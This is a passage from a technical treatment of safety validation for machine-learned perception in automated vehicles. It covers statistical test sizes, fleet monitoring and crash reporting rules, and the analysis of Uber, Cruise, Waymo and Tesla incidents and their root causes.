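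These are the minimum numbers of units when there are no failures. With one failure, an ordinary binomial test at δ = 0.05 would require 473 units instead of 299. The bound also applies only to showing that a target is met. A few units with many false acceptances can be enough to show that it is missed.

When Patel and Jung evaluated by recorded sequence, they had 67 nuScenes test scenes, 9 to 12 of them in rain. Twelve scenes with no false acceptances would support a limit of about 26 per cent, and nine would support about 34 per cent. Even the exploratory limit of 10 per cent needs 36 test scenes, so no detector could have passed in rain.

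A nuScenes scene lasts about 20 seconds, so 667 of them add up to only 3.7 hours of driving. A manufacturer would have to collect them on many days and in many places, because scenes from a single rainy afternoon would share the same car, roads and cloud cover. This is feasible for rain but much harder for conditions such as freezing fog at dawn. Recording a rare condition more often than it occurs in traffic does not harm the test for that condition.

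### Why a thousand frames are not a thousand trials

The evaluations by frame and by sequence use the same recordings. The difference between 168 and 5 decided outcomes comes largely from what counts as an independent unit. Labelled nuScenes frames are half a second apart, so errors cluster in consecutive frames, as in the stop-sign example, and each repeated error adds little information.

A standard formula from survey statistics gives a sense of the effect. If each sequence contributes m frames and the results within a sequence have a correlation of ρ, then n frames are worth about

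n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In one division by frame, the rain test data comprised 414 frames, or about 17 from each of the 24 rain scenes. With a correlation of 0.1 they would be worth about 160 independent frames, and with 0.5 about 46. To be worth the necessary 368, the correlation would have to be below about 0.008, which is hard to believe for pictures of the same street.

The choice of counting unit can reverse a conclusion. Gahtan and Bronstein (2025), in *Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks*, studied how well networks trained on time series perform on new data. When they compared series with the same effective number of independent observations, stronger dependence between observations in a series could narrow the gap between training and test performance, but comparing series of the same raw length led to the opposite conclusion.

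Patel and Jung did not measure the correlation in their data, but they did check whether the pattern of failures came from having neighbouring frames in both the selection and the test data. When they kept each sequence within one of the two sets but still counted frames, every transfer that had broken a limit in at least four of five divisions did so again. The failures in rain and at far distance were therefore probably not caused by how the data were divided, though the stated error probability is too low. Counting whole sequences may be too cautious, because it ignores the variation within each one. But nuScenes scenes cut from the same drive are not independent, so even the number of scenes could be too high as a count of independent samples.

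### Estimating performance condition by condition

Instead of transferring a threshold, developers can estimate performance separately in each condition and weight the results by how often the condition occurs. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, do this with the law of total probability:

P(error) = sum over conditions of P(error in the condition) × P(condition)

They apply it to a PointPillars detector in a car that approaches a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h. At ten frames a second, nine misses in a row make the tracker lose the vehicle, and five more interrupt braking long enough to cause a crash. An approach lasts up to 55 frames, and they therefore count it as dangerous if the detector misses the vehicle in at least 14 of them. They divide the KITTI frames into crowded scenes, which have more than ten objects within 40 metres, and all other scenes.

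| | Other scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate per frame | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper bound on the miss rate (99% confidence) | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Bound on the probability of 14 or more misses | 0.0000115 | 0.00206 |
| Upper bound on the condition's frequency | 97.3% | 4.3% |

Multiplying the last two rows and adding the products gives a total of about 1 in 10,000. Crowded scenes account for 89 per cent of it, although the detector's miss rate was slightly lower there. Their share is high because only 67 frames were crowded, which raises the upper bound on the miss rate. With as many crowded frames as other frames and the same miss rate, the bound would fall to about 5.9 per cent, below the bound for the other scenes. The 89 per cent is therefore a reason to test the detector on more crowded scenes rather than retrain it for them.

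The total also assumes that misses are independent from frame to frame. Salay and colleagues admit that this assumption fails for unusual vehicles, which the detector may miss in every frame. If the detector missed just one stopped vehicle in 1,000 in every frame, the probability of a dangerous approach would be at least 1 in 1,000, ten times their bound.

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, use Bayesian estimates that they update as results come in from the road. The estimate for each situation, such as fog at dawn or dusk, starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. If the estimated probability of rain is only 80 per cent, a failure counts as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 of a failure in dry weather. They tested a camera detector on the BDD100K street scenes. Its recall was 65 per cent over all 24,650 labelled people, 65 per cent in clear daylight and 58 per cent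 on rainy nights. In fog at dawn or dusk it found 5 of 22 people, which gives an estimate of (5 + 1)/(22 + 2) = 25 per cent.

Weighting all situations by their frequency in the dataset gave the same 65 per cent as pooling the data, but with about 21 times as much uncertainty on Herd and colleagues' scale. The extra uncertainty comes from situations with little data and from not knowing exactly how often each situation occurs.

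The fog result may already show that performance is below average in fog, though Herd and colleagues treat it mainly as a reason for more testing. An ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval for 5 out of 22 is about 8 to 45 per cent, well below the average. However, this again assumes independent trials, and several of the 22 people may appear in the same image. Defining situations more finely would separate such cases better, but most situations would have hardly any data.

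Neither method tests whether a threshold chosen in one condition still works in another. A weighted average across conditions can also meet a limit when performance in one condition does not, as with low sun in the safety-contract example. Whether that is acceptable depends on how developers set the target for each condition.

### Was it the rain?

The nuScenes rain label indicates only that it rained during a scene, or perhaps that the road was wet, not how heavily it rained. Rain and clear scenes also differ in location and traffic, so the extra wrong detections may come from the streets where it rained rather than from the rain itself.

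In earlier work on nuScenes, Kuznietsov, Schweickard and Peters (2024), in *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance*, compared six detectors, including PointPillars, and found that which pedestrians they missed depended little on the weather. For the lidar detectors, it depended more on whether the pedestrian was moving. This makes a strong effect of rain in this dataset less certain, though it does not contradict Patel and Jung, who counted wrong detections of cars.

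Differences between recordings can even make detectors appear to work better in bad weather. Yang and Bos (2026), in *Beyond the Snowflakes*, found that five lidar detectors became more accurate as snowfall increased. Filtering out the snowflakes improved the results on one of their two datasets, so falling snow was reducing accuracy there, but the upward trend remained. Cars in the heavy-snow frames had more lidar points on them. Yang and Bos suspect, but have not yet tested, that settled snow makes cars larger and easier for the laser to detect.

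In K-Radar, another dataset, the cause seems to be distance. *L4DR* (2024) reports that 26.8 per cent of labelled objects in normal weather were 50 to 75 metres away, compared with 22.7 per cent in severe weather, where more objects were close. Suppose a detector finds 95 per cent of objects within 25 metres, 80 per cent between 25 and 50 metres and 50 per cent beyond 50 metres, whatever the weather. Its recall would be 77.5 per cent in normal weather and 79.2 per cent in severe weather. In *L4DR*, a radar detector, which weather hardly affects, also did worse in normal weather than in most kinds of bad weather, so the normal-weather scenes themselves must have been harder.

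An assessor can reduce this problem by recording the same routes in dry and wet weather, or by comparing only objects at similar distances and with similar numbers of lidar points. As with the largely hidden cars in Adee's recordings, the raw figure is still the right one to use if the target has to hold in the traffic that rain usually brings. But if all the rain recordings come from one district, a pass or a failure may be weak evidence of whether the target holds in rain elsewhere.

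## Finding insufficiencies in operation

A fleet in daily service encounters rain in every district it serves, as well as conditions that nobody thought to record. Its cars generate far more sensor data than they can send to the developers, so onboard software typically saves a recording only when it detects a trigger, such as sharp braking or a disagreement between two sensors. The choice of triggers largely determines which insufficiencies the developers find.

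### Signals from the fleet

| Signal | Errors it catches | Errors that leave no trace |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between sensors or models | The camera reports an empty lane and the lidar reports a van | Both miss the van |
| Hard braking | Late detections, and braking for obstacles that do not exist | Short misses that gentle braking makes up for, and misses after which the car never brakes |
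| Human takeover | Errors that the driver notices in time | Errors that the driver overlooks, and all errors in a car without a driver |
| Remote-assistance request | Situations in which the car's software registers that it is stuck or uncertain | Confident errors |
| A new model run silently beside the old one | Objects that only one of the two models finds | Objects that both miss |
| Complaints | Behaviour that people can see, such as blocking an ambulance | Wrong outputs that did not visibly change the drive |
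| Crash reports | Errors that ended in a collision | The same errors when nothing was in the way |

A recorder triggered by hard braking does not capture short misses, in which the model detects an object slightly late. In the earlier example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second could first detect the broken-down van at 80 metres. If recording starts at a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, the car needs to brake that hard only when it starts braking within 50 metres of the van. The car takes 1.5 seconds to cover the 30 metres in between, so any shorter miss goes unrecorded. A lower threshold would catch shorter misses, but it would also record thousands of ordinary stops at traffic lights.

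Takeovers depend on the driver's attention and are hard to interpret. A driver who brakes for a van may have noticed an error or may just prefer to brake earlier than the car does. Developers can simulate what the car would have done without the driver, but only for the takeovers that happened. Drivers who don't know that the system is impaired have no reason to take over. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating nine crashes in glare, dust and similar conditions. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla, its investigators wrote that the drivers may not have known that the conditions were impairing the system.

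A new model can be run silently, often called shadow mode, by giving it the same sensor data as the old one and saving its outputs without letting them control the car. Suppose the outputs of the old and new detectors differ on 2,000 images, and human reviewers find that the new one is right on 1,500. The new detector is probably better, but the comparison doesn't reveal vans that both missed, and detectors trained on the same images are likely to share many misses. Shadow mode is also less informative for planners, because it is an open-loop test.

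Complaints can reveal behaviour that causes no collision. According to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026), NHTSA warned developers in July 2026 of "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. Some had failed to recognise or respond to flares, smoke or traffic cones. A firefighter can see that a car drove past a flare, but cannot tell whether its perception system failed to detect the flare or its planner failed to respond to it.

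### Objects that no sensor detects

A low number of disagreements between sensors can be misleading, because sensors also agree when both miss the same object. Suppose a fleet passes 1,000 stationary vans, of which the camera misses 10 and the lidar misses 20. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss 0.2 of the same vans on average, and the log contains about 30 disagreements. But if heavy spray impairs both sensors at once, they might miss five of the same vans, even if each sensor's total stays the same. The log then contains 20 disagreements, a third fewer, although the number of vans that neither sensor detected is 25 times as high.

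Developers might try to estimate the missing vans with a method that ecologists use to count animals from two rounds of trapping. If the camera finds n₁ vans, the lidar finds n₂ and both find m, the estimated total is

n₁ × n₂ / m

With spray, the formula gives 990 × 980 / 975 = 995.1. The sensors together found 995 vans, so by this estimate they missed almost none, but they actually missed five. The formula assumes that the sensors miss vans independently, but spray makes their misses dependent.

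To find these vans, developers need information that the car did not have at the time. A detector that misses a van at 80 metres often detects it at 20, so software can later track the van backwards through the recording and mark the earlier images in which it was missed. This fails if none of the car's sensors picked up the van. However, another car that passes the same place may record it, and a road authority's list of closures may reveal an overlooked construction zone. Looking back through the recording would also have revealed the partly hidden stop sign that all five detectors at first missed in Vassilev and colleagues' test with a real car.

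Developers can also have people label randomly chosen minutes of driving, whether or not a trigger fired. This is the simplest way to get an unbiased failure rate, because the number of minutes checked is known. But it often misses rare conditions. If a condition occurs in one minute out of 10,000, a sample of 1,000 minutes has about a 10 per cent chance of including it.

### Field data and risk under ISO/PAS 8800

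Clause 14 of ISO/PAS 8800, "Measures during operation", covers the use of such data. The August 2024 draft of the clause begins with planning for operation and with continual and periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument. It then covers, in order, technical safety measures, guidance against misuse, field data collection, and the evaluation of field risk and countermeasures. It ends with retraining, re-validation, re-approval and re-deployment. In this sequence, a team evaluates the risk before choosing a remedy, which may be something other than retraining.

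For the van in low sun, field data collection records both how often the cars encounter the condition and how often they fail in it. Suppose the fleet of 3,000 cars from the earlier example, which covers 600,000 kilometres a day, encounters a stationary vehicle in low sun once every 20,000 kilometres. That is 30 encounters a day, or 3,000 in 100 days. If reviewers find that the detector missed the vehicle for more than a second in three of these encounters, the measured failure rate is 0.1 per cent.

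The team evaluates the risk by comparing this rate with the rate assumed in the safety argument. For three observed events, the Poisson distribution gives an upper limit of about 7.75 expected events at 95 per cent confidence, so the true rate could be as high as 0.26 per cent. If the assumed rate was no more than 0.2 per cent, the field data are compatible with that assumption but do not yet support it. The team could keep the cars from driving into a low sun until it has more data. It would also have to ask how many vans are missing from the count, because a van that no sensor detected is counted as neither a failure nor an encounter.

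### Reporting duties

In the United States, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. It requires the companies it names to report crashes in which an automated system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The reporting requirements are different for automated driving systems, which do all the driving within their ODD, and Level 2 driver assistance, which controls steering and speed while the driver must watch the road.

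| What the crash caused | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| A death, transport to hospital, an air bag deployment or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| None of these, but a vehicle needed towing | Report within five days | No report |
| None of the above, but probably more than $1,000 in property damage | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
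| Less damage, but the car struck something or was the only vehicle involved | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |

If a car bumps a van at walking pace and does $800 of damage, the company has to report the crash if the van is a robotaxi, but not if it only has driver assistance. The reporting deadlines run from the day the company learns of the crash, and an unverified allegation is enough to start them. A company that fails to report a crash can face civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

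The order defines a crash as a physical impact, so it does not cover near misses. Some of these problems become public through recall reports, which are separately required for safety defects. Waymo, which operates robotaxis, filed such reports after its cars started moving again too early at stopped school buses (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025)) and because they might slow down for flooded lanes without stopping (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026)). NHTSA considered a voluntary oversight programme for automated vehicles but withdrew the proposal in June 2026, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

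European Union law ties reporting to type approval, the official permission to sell a type of vehicle. Regulation 2018/858 requires manufacturers to inform the authorities immediately if a vehicle presents a serious risk. Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 also requires manufacturers of fully automated vehicles to report on the vehicles' safety in service.

UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping already requires manufacturers to monitor safety-relevant incidents and report critical ones to the approval authority. A broader regulation will extend such duties to fully driverless systems. The UN's vehicle-regulation forum approved it on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulations, lists it as number 185. Manufacturers will need an audited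 safety management system and must continuously monitor and report performance on the road (UN News, 2026). The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the drafts rely more on these measures and on a safety case than on strict pass/fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Much of the evidence will therefore come from field data.

After the vote, Regulation 185 takes effect only after the United Nations (2026) notifies the countries that are party to the underlying agreement. It then enters into force on the date stated in its text, except in countries that have objected or declined to apply it from that date. The drafting group already lists in-service monitoring and reporting among the items that need amendment or improvement, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG*.

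### Crash counts and what distorts them

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the exposure, such as kilometres driven or encounters with a condition. The US order supplies only the number of crashes. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* states that companies do not have to submit how many vehicles they operate or how far these drive. A company can therefore report more crashes than another and still have a lower crash rate. For example, 60 crashes in 100 million kilometres is a rate of 0.6 per million kilometres, while 15 crashes in 10 million kilometres is a rate of 1.5.

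Kilometres driven can also be the wrong measure of exposure. To estimate how often a detector fails in glare, developers need to know how many obstacles the car approached in glare, and no public crash database contains that number.

Under the reporting rules, which crashes are reported also depends on what companies learn about them. Robotaxi operators own their cars and can usually retrieve detailed recordings soon after a crash. Most cars with Level 2 assistance are driven by private owners, and a manufacturer whose cars transmit little data may learn of a crash only if the owner gets in touch. If two manufacturers each have 100 reportable crashes, and one learns of 90 and the other of 30, the one with poorer data will look three times as safe. NHTSA therefore warns against treating the reports as statistically representative of all crashes.

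This bias may partly explain Tesla's large share of the reports. According to Engadget's *Trump’s team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes*, which relays a Reuters investigation, Tesla accounted for 40 of the 45 fatal crashes reported at the time. Law professor Bryant Walker Smith pointed out that Tesla has more cars with such technology on the road and collects more real-time crash data than other companies. Neither point shows that Tesla's crash rate is low, because the number of kilometres driven is missing for every company.

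Reported crash counts can change when the reporting rules change, even when safety does not. The 2025 amendment introduced a damage threshold for minor crashes of automated driving systems, so the monthly count could have fallen in June 2025 even if the cars drove as before. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticised the amendment for dropping some reports and doing little about underreporting.

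The confidentiality rules also make performance insufficiencies harder to find. Companies may ask NHTSA to withhold three fields: the software version, whether the car was within its ODD, and the narrative of the crash. An engineer would need these fields to tell a detector's failure from use outside the permitted conditions, or to check whether an update had already fixed the problem.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

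On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the class changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not infer that she was crossing. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in such cases, to avoid braking for false alarms.

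The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour, or 20 metres per second, and was some 110 metres from Herzberg when it first detected her. A gentle deceleration of 1.8 metres per second squared would have stopped it in time. When the one-second delay ended, the car was about four metres from her.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors. The investigators also found that the system's design did not account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

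The record contains evidence of all three kinds of error. The unstable classification is a performance insufficiency, presumably of a learned model. The failure to allow for people crossing elsewhere is a gap in the specification, and the one-second delay is a flaw in the logic that planned the car's response. The cause of the changing classifications remains unknown. A stable classification might not have been enough, since the software did not expect a pedestrian to cross there.

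### Cruise and the articulated bus

On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated city bus in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. This appears to be the collision, from Koopman and Widen's list, used earlier as an example of an unclear specification.

Cruise recalled the software in 300 vehicles and attributed the collision to an inaccurate prediction of the bus's movement. The car had at first seen both halves of the bus. When the rear half blocked the car's view of the front half, the software kept predicting the bus's movement from the front half, and the car braked too late.

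This points to an error in tracking and prediction, between perception and planning. The car's sensors had picked up the part of the bus that the car hit, so the record contains no evidence of a detection failure. A performance insufficiency of a learned model is possible, but the published explanation leaves open whether a learned model or hand-written rules produced the prediction. A gap in the specification is also possible.

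### Waymo and the utility pole

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car pulling over in an alley in Phoenix hit a wooden utility pole at 8 miles per hour. The pole stood at road level, with no kerb in front of it. Waymo recalled the software in 672 vehicles.

According to Waymo's recall report, three conditions had to coincide for such a collision. The car's map showed no hard road edge between the pole and the drivable surface, the perception system had given the pole a low "damage score", and the pole was in the car's intended path. A damage score presumably helps a car distinguish objects it can drive over, such as a plastic bag, from objects it must avoid.

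The system had evidently detected the pole, since it gave the pole a score. The low score is an output insufficiency in perception. If a learned model calculated the score, it is also evidence of a performance insufficiency in that model, but Waymo did not publish how the system calculates the score or why the pole's was low. The missing edge is a gap in the map or in the requirements for the map. Because both inputs were wrong, the planner received little indication that it should avoid the pole, so the record contains no clear evidence of a separate planning error.

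### Tesla's system in reduced visibility

NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024 into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Level 2 system that relies on cameras alone, after four reported crashes in poor visibility. By March 2026 there were nine, including one in which a pedestrian died. Seven of the nine have report numbers under the crash-reporting order. NHTSA closed the first stage of the investigation with a summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which states that FSD had not recognised common conditions that impaired its view, or had warned the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

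NHTSA has not published a final cause. The alleged defect is that FSD's degradation detection, the software meant to recognise when camera visibility is too poor, fails to detect this and warn the driver appropriately. Tesla started work on an update to this software on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed in the cars.

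The record supports a performance insufficiency in perception, although NHTSA has not reached a conclusion. The system missed vehicles in its path under conditions that degrade camera images, and the summary mentions no broken camera. The degradation detection, which should have compensated for this insufficiency, seems to have one of its own. Nothing published points to a planning error, because a planner would not be expected to brake when perception reports an empty lane. The specification may also have a gap, since Tesla has not published which visibility conditions it required FSD to handle or to hand over to the driver.

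In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla which visibility conditions the system cannot recognise and how far away it can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare compared with clear conditions. It also asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode. The mileage would supply part of the missing exposure data, but NHTSA did not ask for separate figures for driving in glare and in clear conditions. The number of crashes is also uncertain. Tesla told investigators that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this may have led to underreporting. Electrek reported that the agency was examining six more incidents that might be related.

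### Waymo in closed freeway construction zones

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs announcing that a freeway ramp was closed and entered planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to help its cars identify closures. On 18 May, seven more cars entered freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones that marked the closure. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided on 8 June to recall the software in 3,871 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The figure counts every car with the affected software, not only those that entered construction zones.

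According to Waymo's description of the defect, the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The field for describing the cause is blank, even in the version Waymo amended on 2 July. The remedy addresses both possibilities by improving the recognition of construction zones, giving them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowing the car when it detects that it may be inside one.

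The evidence for a performance insufficiency in Phoenix is fairly good, since the report states that the cars "did not recognize" the closure signs. It does not state whether a learned detector missed the signs or a later component failed to interpret them. The Bay Area record supports a performance insufficiency, a planning error, or both. A specification gap could also have contributed if the developers had never defined how a closed lane ranks against, for example, a slow lorry ahead.

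The number of closures that the cars handled correctly is also missing. Thirteen entries would be a failure rate of 1.3 per cent in 1,000 encounters, but 0.013 per cent in 100,000. The seven Bay Area entries all happened on one day. If they involved the same roadworks, they are closer to one trial than to seven, like consecutive frames of one recording.

An engineer would need the internal recordings of each entry to separate the two possible causes. If the cones are missing from the car's list of detected objects, perception failed. If the list contains the cones but no lane closure, the system failed to interpret the cones. If it contains both, the planner routed the car into the lane despite the closure.

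## Tracing an observed error to its cause

After establishing that perception missed the cones, an engineer still has to find out why. The training images may have included few cones at night, the people who labelled them may have skipped distant cones, or the camera's resolution may have been too low to show the cones. Collecting more images would fix only the first problem. To find the cause, the engineer reproduces the error, locates the element that produced it, identifies the condition that triggers it, proposes possible causes and runs an experiment to distinguish between them.

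### Reproducing the error

The engineer replays the recorded sensor data through the software version that was running in the car. If the detector misses the cones again, the engineer can study the miss as often as necessary. If it finds them, something differed between the car and the replay. *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger, 2020), a paper on deep neural networks in highly automated driving, mentions sensor data lost on the way to the network when a buffer overflows. It also counts a computation that takes too long as an error in itself.

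The network in the car may also differ slightly from the one on the developers' workstation. Developers often store its parameters with fewer digits so that it fits the car's computer, and the rounding can push a faint detection below the confidence threshold. According to Hawkins, ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to identify such differences and evaluate their effect on safety. Ansys' *Safety of AI/ML Systems in Road Vehicles* (2026), a software vendor's guide, recommends a back-to-back comparison of the workstation and car versions. If the workstation version finds 950 of 1,000 cones and the car's version finds 920 in the same images, the conversion has caused the network to miss 30 more cones. If the two versions agree on every image, the engineer should check whether the images reached the network late or incomplete.

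Some apparent model errors are caused by incorrect labels. Adee's experts found a labelling error eight times when they reviewed surprising lidar scenes, so the engineer should check the label before looking for a flaw in the detector.

### Locating the element

The engineer locates the element by writing the cones' true positions into the object list and rerunning the rest of the software. If the car stays out of the closed lane, correct detection would have prevented the entry. If it still enters the lane, prediction or planning has a separate insufficiency that the missing cones had hidden.

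Czarnecki and Kuwajima do this more formally with STEAM, their model of errors over time, and an analysis method called MoSAFE. MoSAFE starts from a hazardous behaviour, such as an interruption of braking, and works backwards through the vehicle's elements. For each element, it derives the weakest precondition, the least restrictive condition on the element's errors that is enough to produce the behaviour. The results form a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of causes that can lead to an unwanted event. Where an exact derivation is too difficult, MoSAFE uses a cautious approximation.

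In the example of the broken-down van, suppose the tyres allow a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared. At 20 metres per second, the car needs 25 metres to stop. It could detect the van from 80 metres away, so it can travel for 55 metres, or 2.75 seconds, before it must brake. The hazardous pattern is therefore an initial failure to detect the van for longer than 2.75 seconds. If the recording shows a gap of only one second, the missed detections do not explain the crash on their own, and the engineer should examine tracking, planning and the brakes.

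*Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) uses videos of automated vehicles in traffic to sort wrong outputs by function, such as perception or path planning. It does not sort them by origin because it treats the origins of functional insufficiencies as too diverse to classify comprehensively. Outsiders can sort outputs by function without the developers' records, but a cone missed because of glare ends up in the same category as one missed because of bad training labels.

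### Finding the triggering condition

The engineer changes the conditions that affect the system's inputs one at a time, as with the parked ambulance in the stop-sign simulations. For example, the engineer could test whether the broken-down van's colour mattered by driving past the same van in another colour.

*CorrectAD* (2025), a system that automatically improves end-to-end driving models, uses another AI model to identify the causes of failures. This model receives video from six directions and the planned path that led to a collision. It then outputs whether the foreground, the background or the weather was responsible, with a confidence score, such as "Yes, 0.8". This can sort thousands of failures quickly, but each answer is only a hypothesis, because no one has rerun the scene in different weather, for example, to check whether the collision still happens. The three categories also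 describe only triggers. If the answer is "weather", engineers still don't know whether the training data lacked rain or the rain blocked the camera's view.

### Classes of root cause

A list of possible causes keeps the engineer from settling on the most familiar one, which for a learned model is usually missing data.

| Class of cause | Example in perception | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
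| Incomplete specification | Nobody required the detector to recognise people in wheelchairs | No requirement for the vehicle, detector or data covers them |
| Missing or unbalanced data | The training images show thousands of adults but few children | Images of children reduce the misses more than other added images do |
| Wrong labels | Boxes around half-hidden cyclists cover only the visible half | Correcting the boxes and retraining on the same images reduces the errors |
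| Spurious correlation | Stop signs in the training images nearly always stand at junctions, and the detector misses one on a straight road | The result changes when only the background changes |
| Unsuitable architecture or training | The network shrinks each image until a distant child covers three pixels | A network with finer resolution finds the child after training on the same images |
| Poor calibration | Of the boxes with a confidence score of 0.9, only 60 per cent are correct | The scores differ from the measured share of correct boxes |
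| Distribution shift | A detector from European cities does worse in Asian ones | Performance falls on new recordings but not on old ones |
| Differences between development and vehicle hardware | The car's version of the network loses faint detections through rounding | The two versions return different boxes for the same image |

These classes overlap. If a model fails in Asian cities because it was trained without images of them, the cause is a gap in the data if the developers always planned to operate there, but a distribution shift if the car moved there later. Specification and data causes overlap too. *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the testing and certification company UL Solutions, describes a model that misses a kind of animal on the road because an insufficient specification left that animal out of the training data. It calls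 this a specification insufficiency. An engineer would have to check the requirements to confirm that, as with the horse-drawn carriage.

Wrong labels have many causes. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) is a case study of six companies and four research institutes in Europe and the UK. It identifies 18 recurring problems, of which six concern completeness, five accuracy and seven consistency. They include wrong classes, badly placed boxes, omitted edge cases and sensors that are out of sync with each other. Practitioners confirmed that the list was useful for root-cause analysis. Several entries, such as ambiguous instructions and limited review, are themselves causes of bad labels. An engineer who finds that 5 per cent of boxes are wrong can check for these causes, since correcting the boxes will not prevent the same mistakes in the next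 batch.

### Comparing the taxonomies

Burton illustrates a method of analysis with an excerpt from a table for pedestrian detection:

| Error | Insufficiency | Cause | Measure during development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong class | Lack of generalisation | Incomplete specification, limited oversight | Balanced training set |
| Wrong class | Unreliable confidence | Uncalibrated scores | Temperature scaling |
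| Missed pedestrian | Lack of robustness | Sensitivity to minor changes in the input | Adversarial training |
| Missed pedestrian | Lack of generalisation | Incomplete specification, limited oversight | Balanced training set |
| False detection | Reliance on misleading features | Spurious correlations in the training data | Changes to the training set |
| False detection | Lack of generalisation | Distribution shift | None |

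"Limited oversight" means people cannot check a model's answers on enough inputs. Temperature scaling divides the network's raw scores by a single number, chosen so that the resulting confidence matches the network's measured accuracy. Adversarial training adds images slightly altered to fool the network to its training data.

Burton distinguishes inductive from deductive analysis. An inductive analysis starts from possible insufficiencies and their causes and works forward to the safety goals they could violate, while a deductive one starts from a failure found in validation and works back to its cause. The table is inductive, and an engineer who reads it backwards from a missed pedestrian reaches two rows, lack of robustness and failure to generalise. In the first case, a small change such as sensor noise should make the detector lose pedestrians it otherwise finds. In the second, the detector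 should miss a whole kind of pedestrian even in clean images, and adversarial training may do little to help.

The excerpt has no rows for wrong labels or the car's hardware, so a team that used it as a complete checklist would overlook both. A cause can also lead to errors other than those listed beside it. For example, distribution shift appears only beside false detections, but it can also make a detector miss objects.

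Sämann and colleagues divide causes by whether developers can influence them. Inherited causes come from the principles of current AI technology, which may be unable to reproduce common sense, for example. Acquired causes come from development, which includes specifying the operational design domain and the data, designing and training the network, and processing its outputs. Both lead to five kinds of insufficiency: lack of generalisation, robustness, explainability, plausibility or efficiency. For example, a detector lacks plausibility if it reports a pedestrian where it is physically impossible for one to be. It lacks efficiency if it needs too much computing time, which can leave the car's computer without the capacity to run a second network that checks it.

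Sämann and colleagues accept inherited causes as given and concentrate on the acquired ones. This is practical, but a team could too easily declare a persistent error inherited. Disproving that claim would require a comparison with a different technology, whereas testing an acquired cause may only take a better data set. Lack of explainability also fits poorly on the list, because it makes the reason for a missed person harder to find but does not cause the miss. Burton accordingly treats it as a factor that limits causal analysis.

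STEAM describes precisely when a sequence of errors becomes hazardous and how errors pass from perception to planning, but it traces them back only as far as an insufficiency in an element. An engineer can use it to decide which misses need a diagnosis, then look up possible causes in Burton's table.

ISO/PAS 8800 has a subclause on root cause classes, placed between the cause-and-effect chain and a classification of errors by their safety impact. According to Hawkins's summary of the specification, developers must analyse their data sets for insufficiencies, the root causes of these insufficiencies and their potential to violate a safety requirement. Developers must also be able to trace each refined safety requirement to its origin, which may be a requirement on the whole AI system or the root cause of an insufficiency. A team that finds that poor labels caused its model to miss cyclists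 can therefore justify a new labelling requirement by citing that diagnosis.

ISO's August 2024 draft also has annex entries on distribution shift, verifying which features a model uses, and differences in the vehicle's computing environment. All three correspond to classes in the list above.

Abbaspour and colleagues built a cause tree for their hands-off driving function, which could wrongly switch on beside a motorway, and traced the hazard to a "latent learning problem". Missing data, wrong labels and an unsuitable network would all fit that description, so the tree alone can show where experiments should begin but not which of these is the cause.

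### Experiments that separate the causes

An experiment can distinguish between two possible causes only if they would produce different results. The engineer should write down the result expected from each cause before running the experiment, because almost any result can later seem to confirm a favoured explanation.

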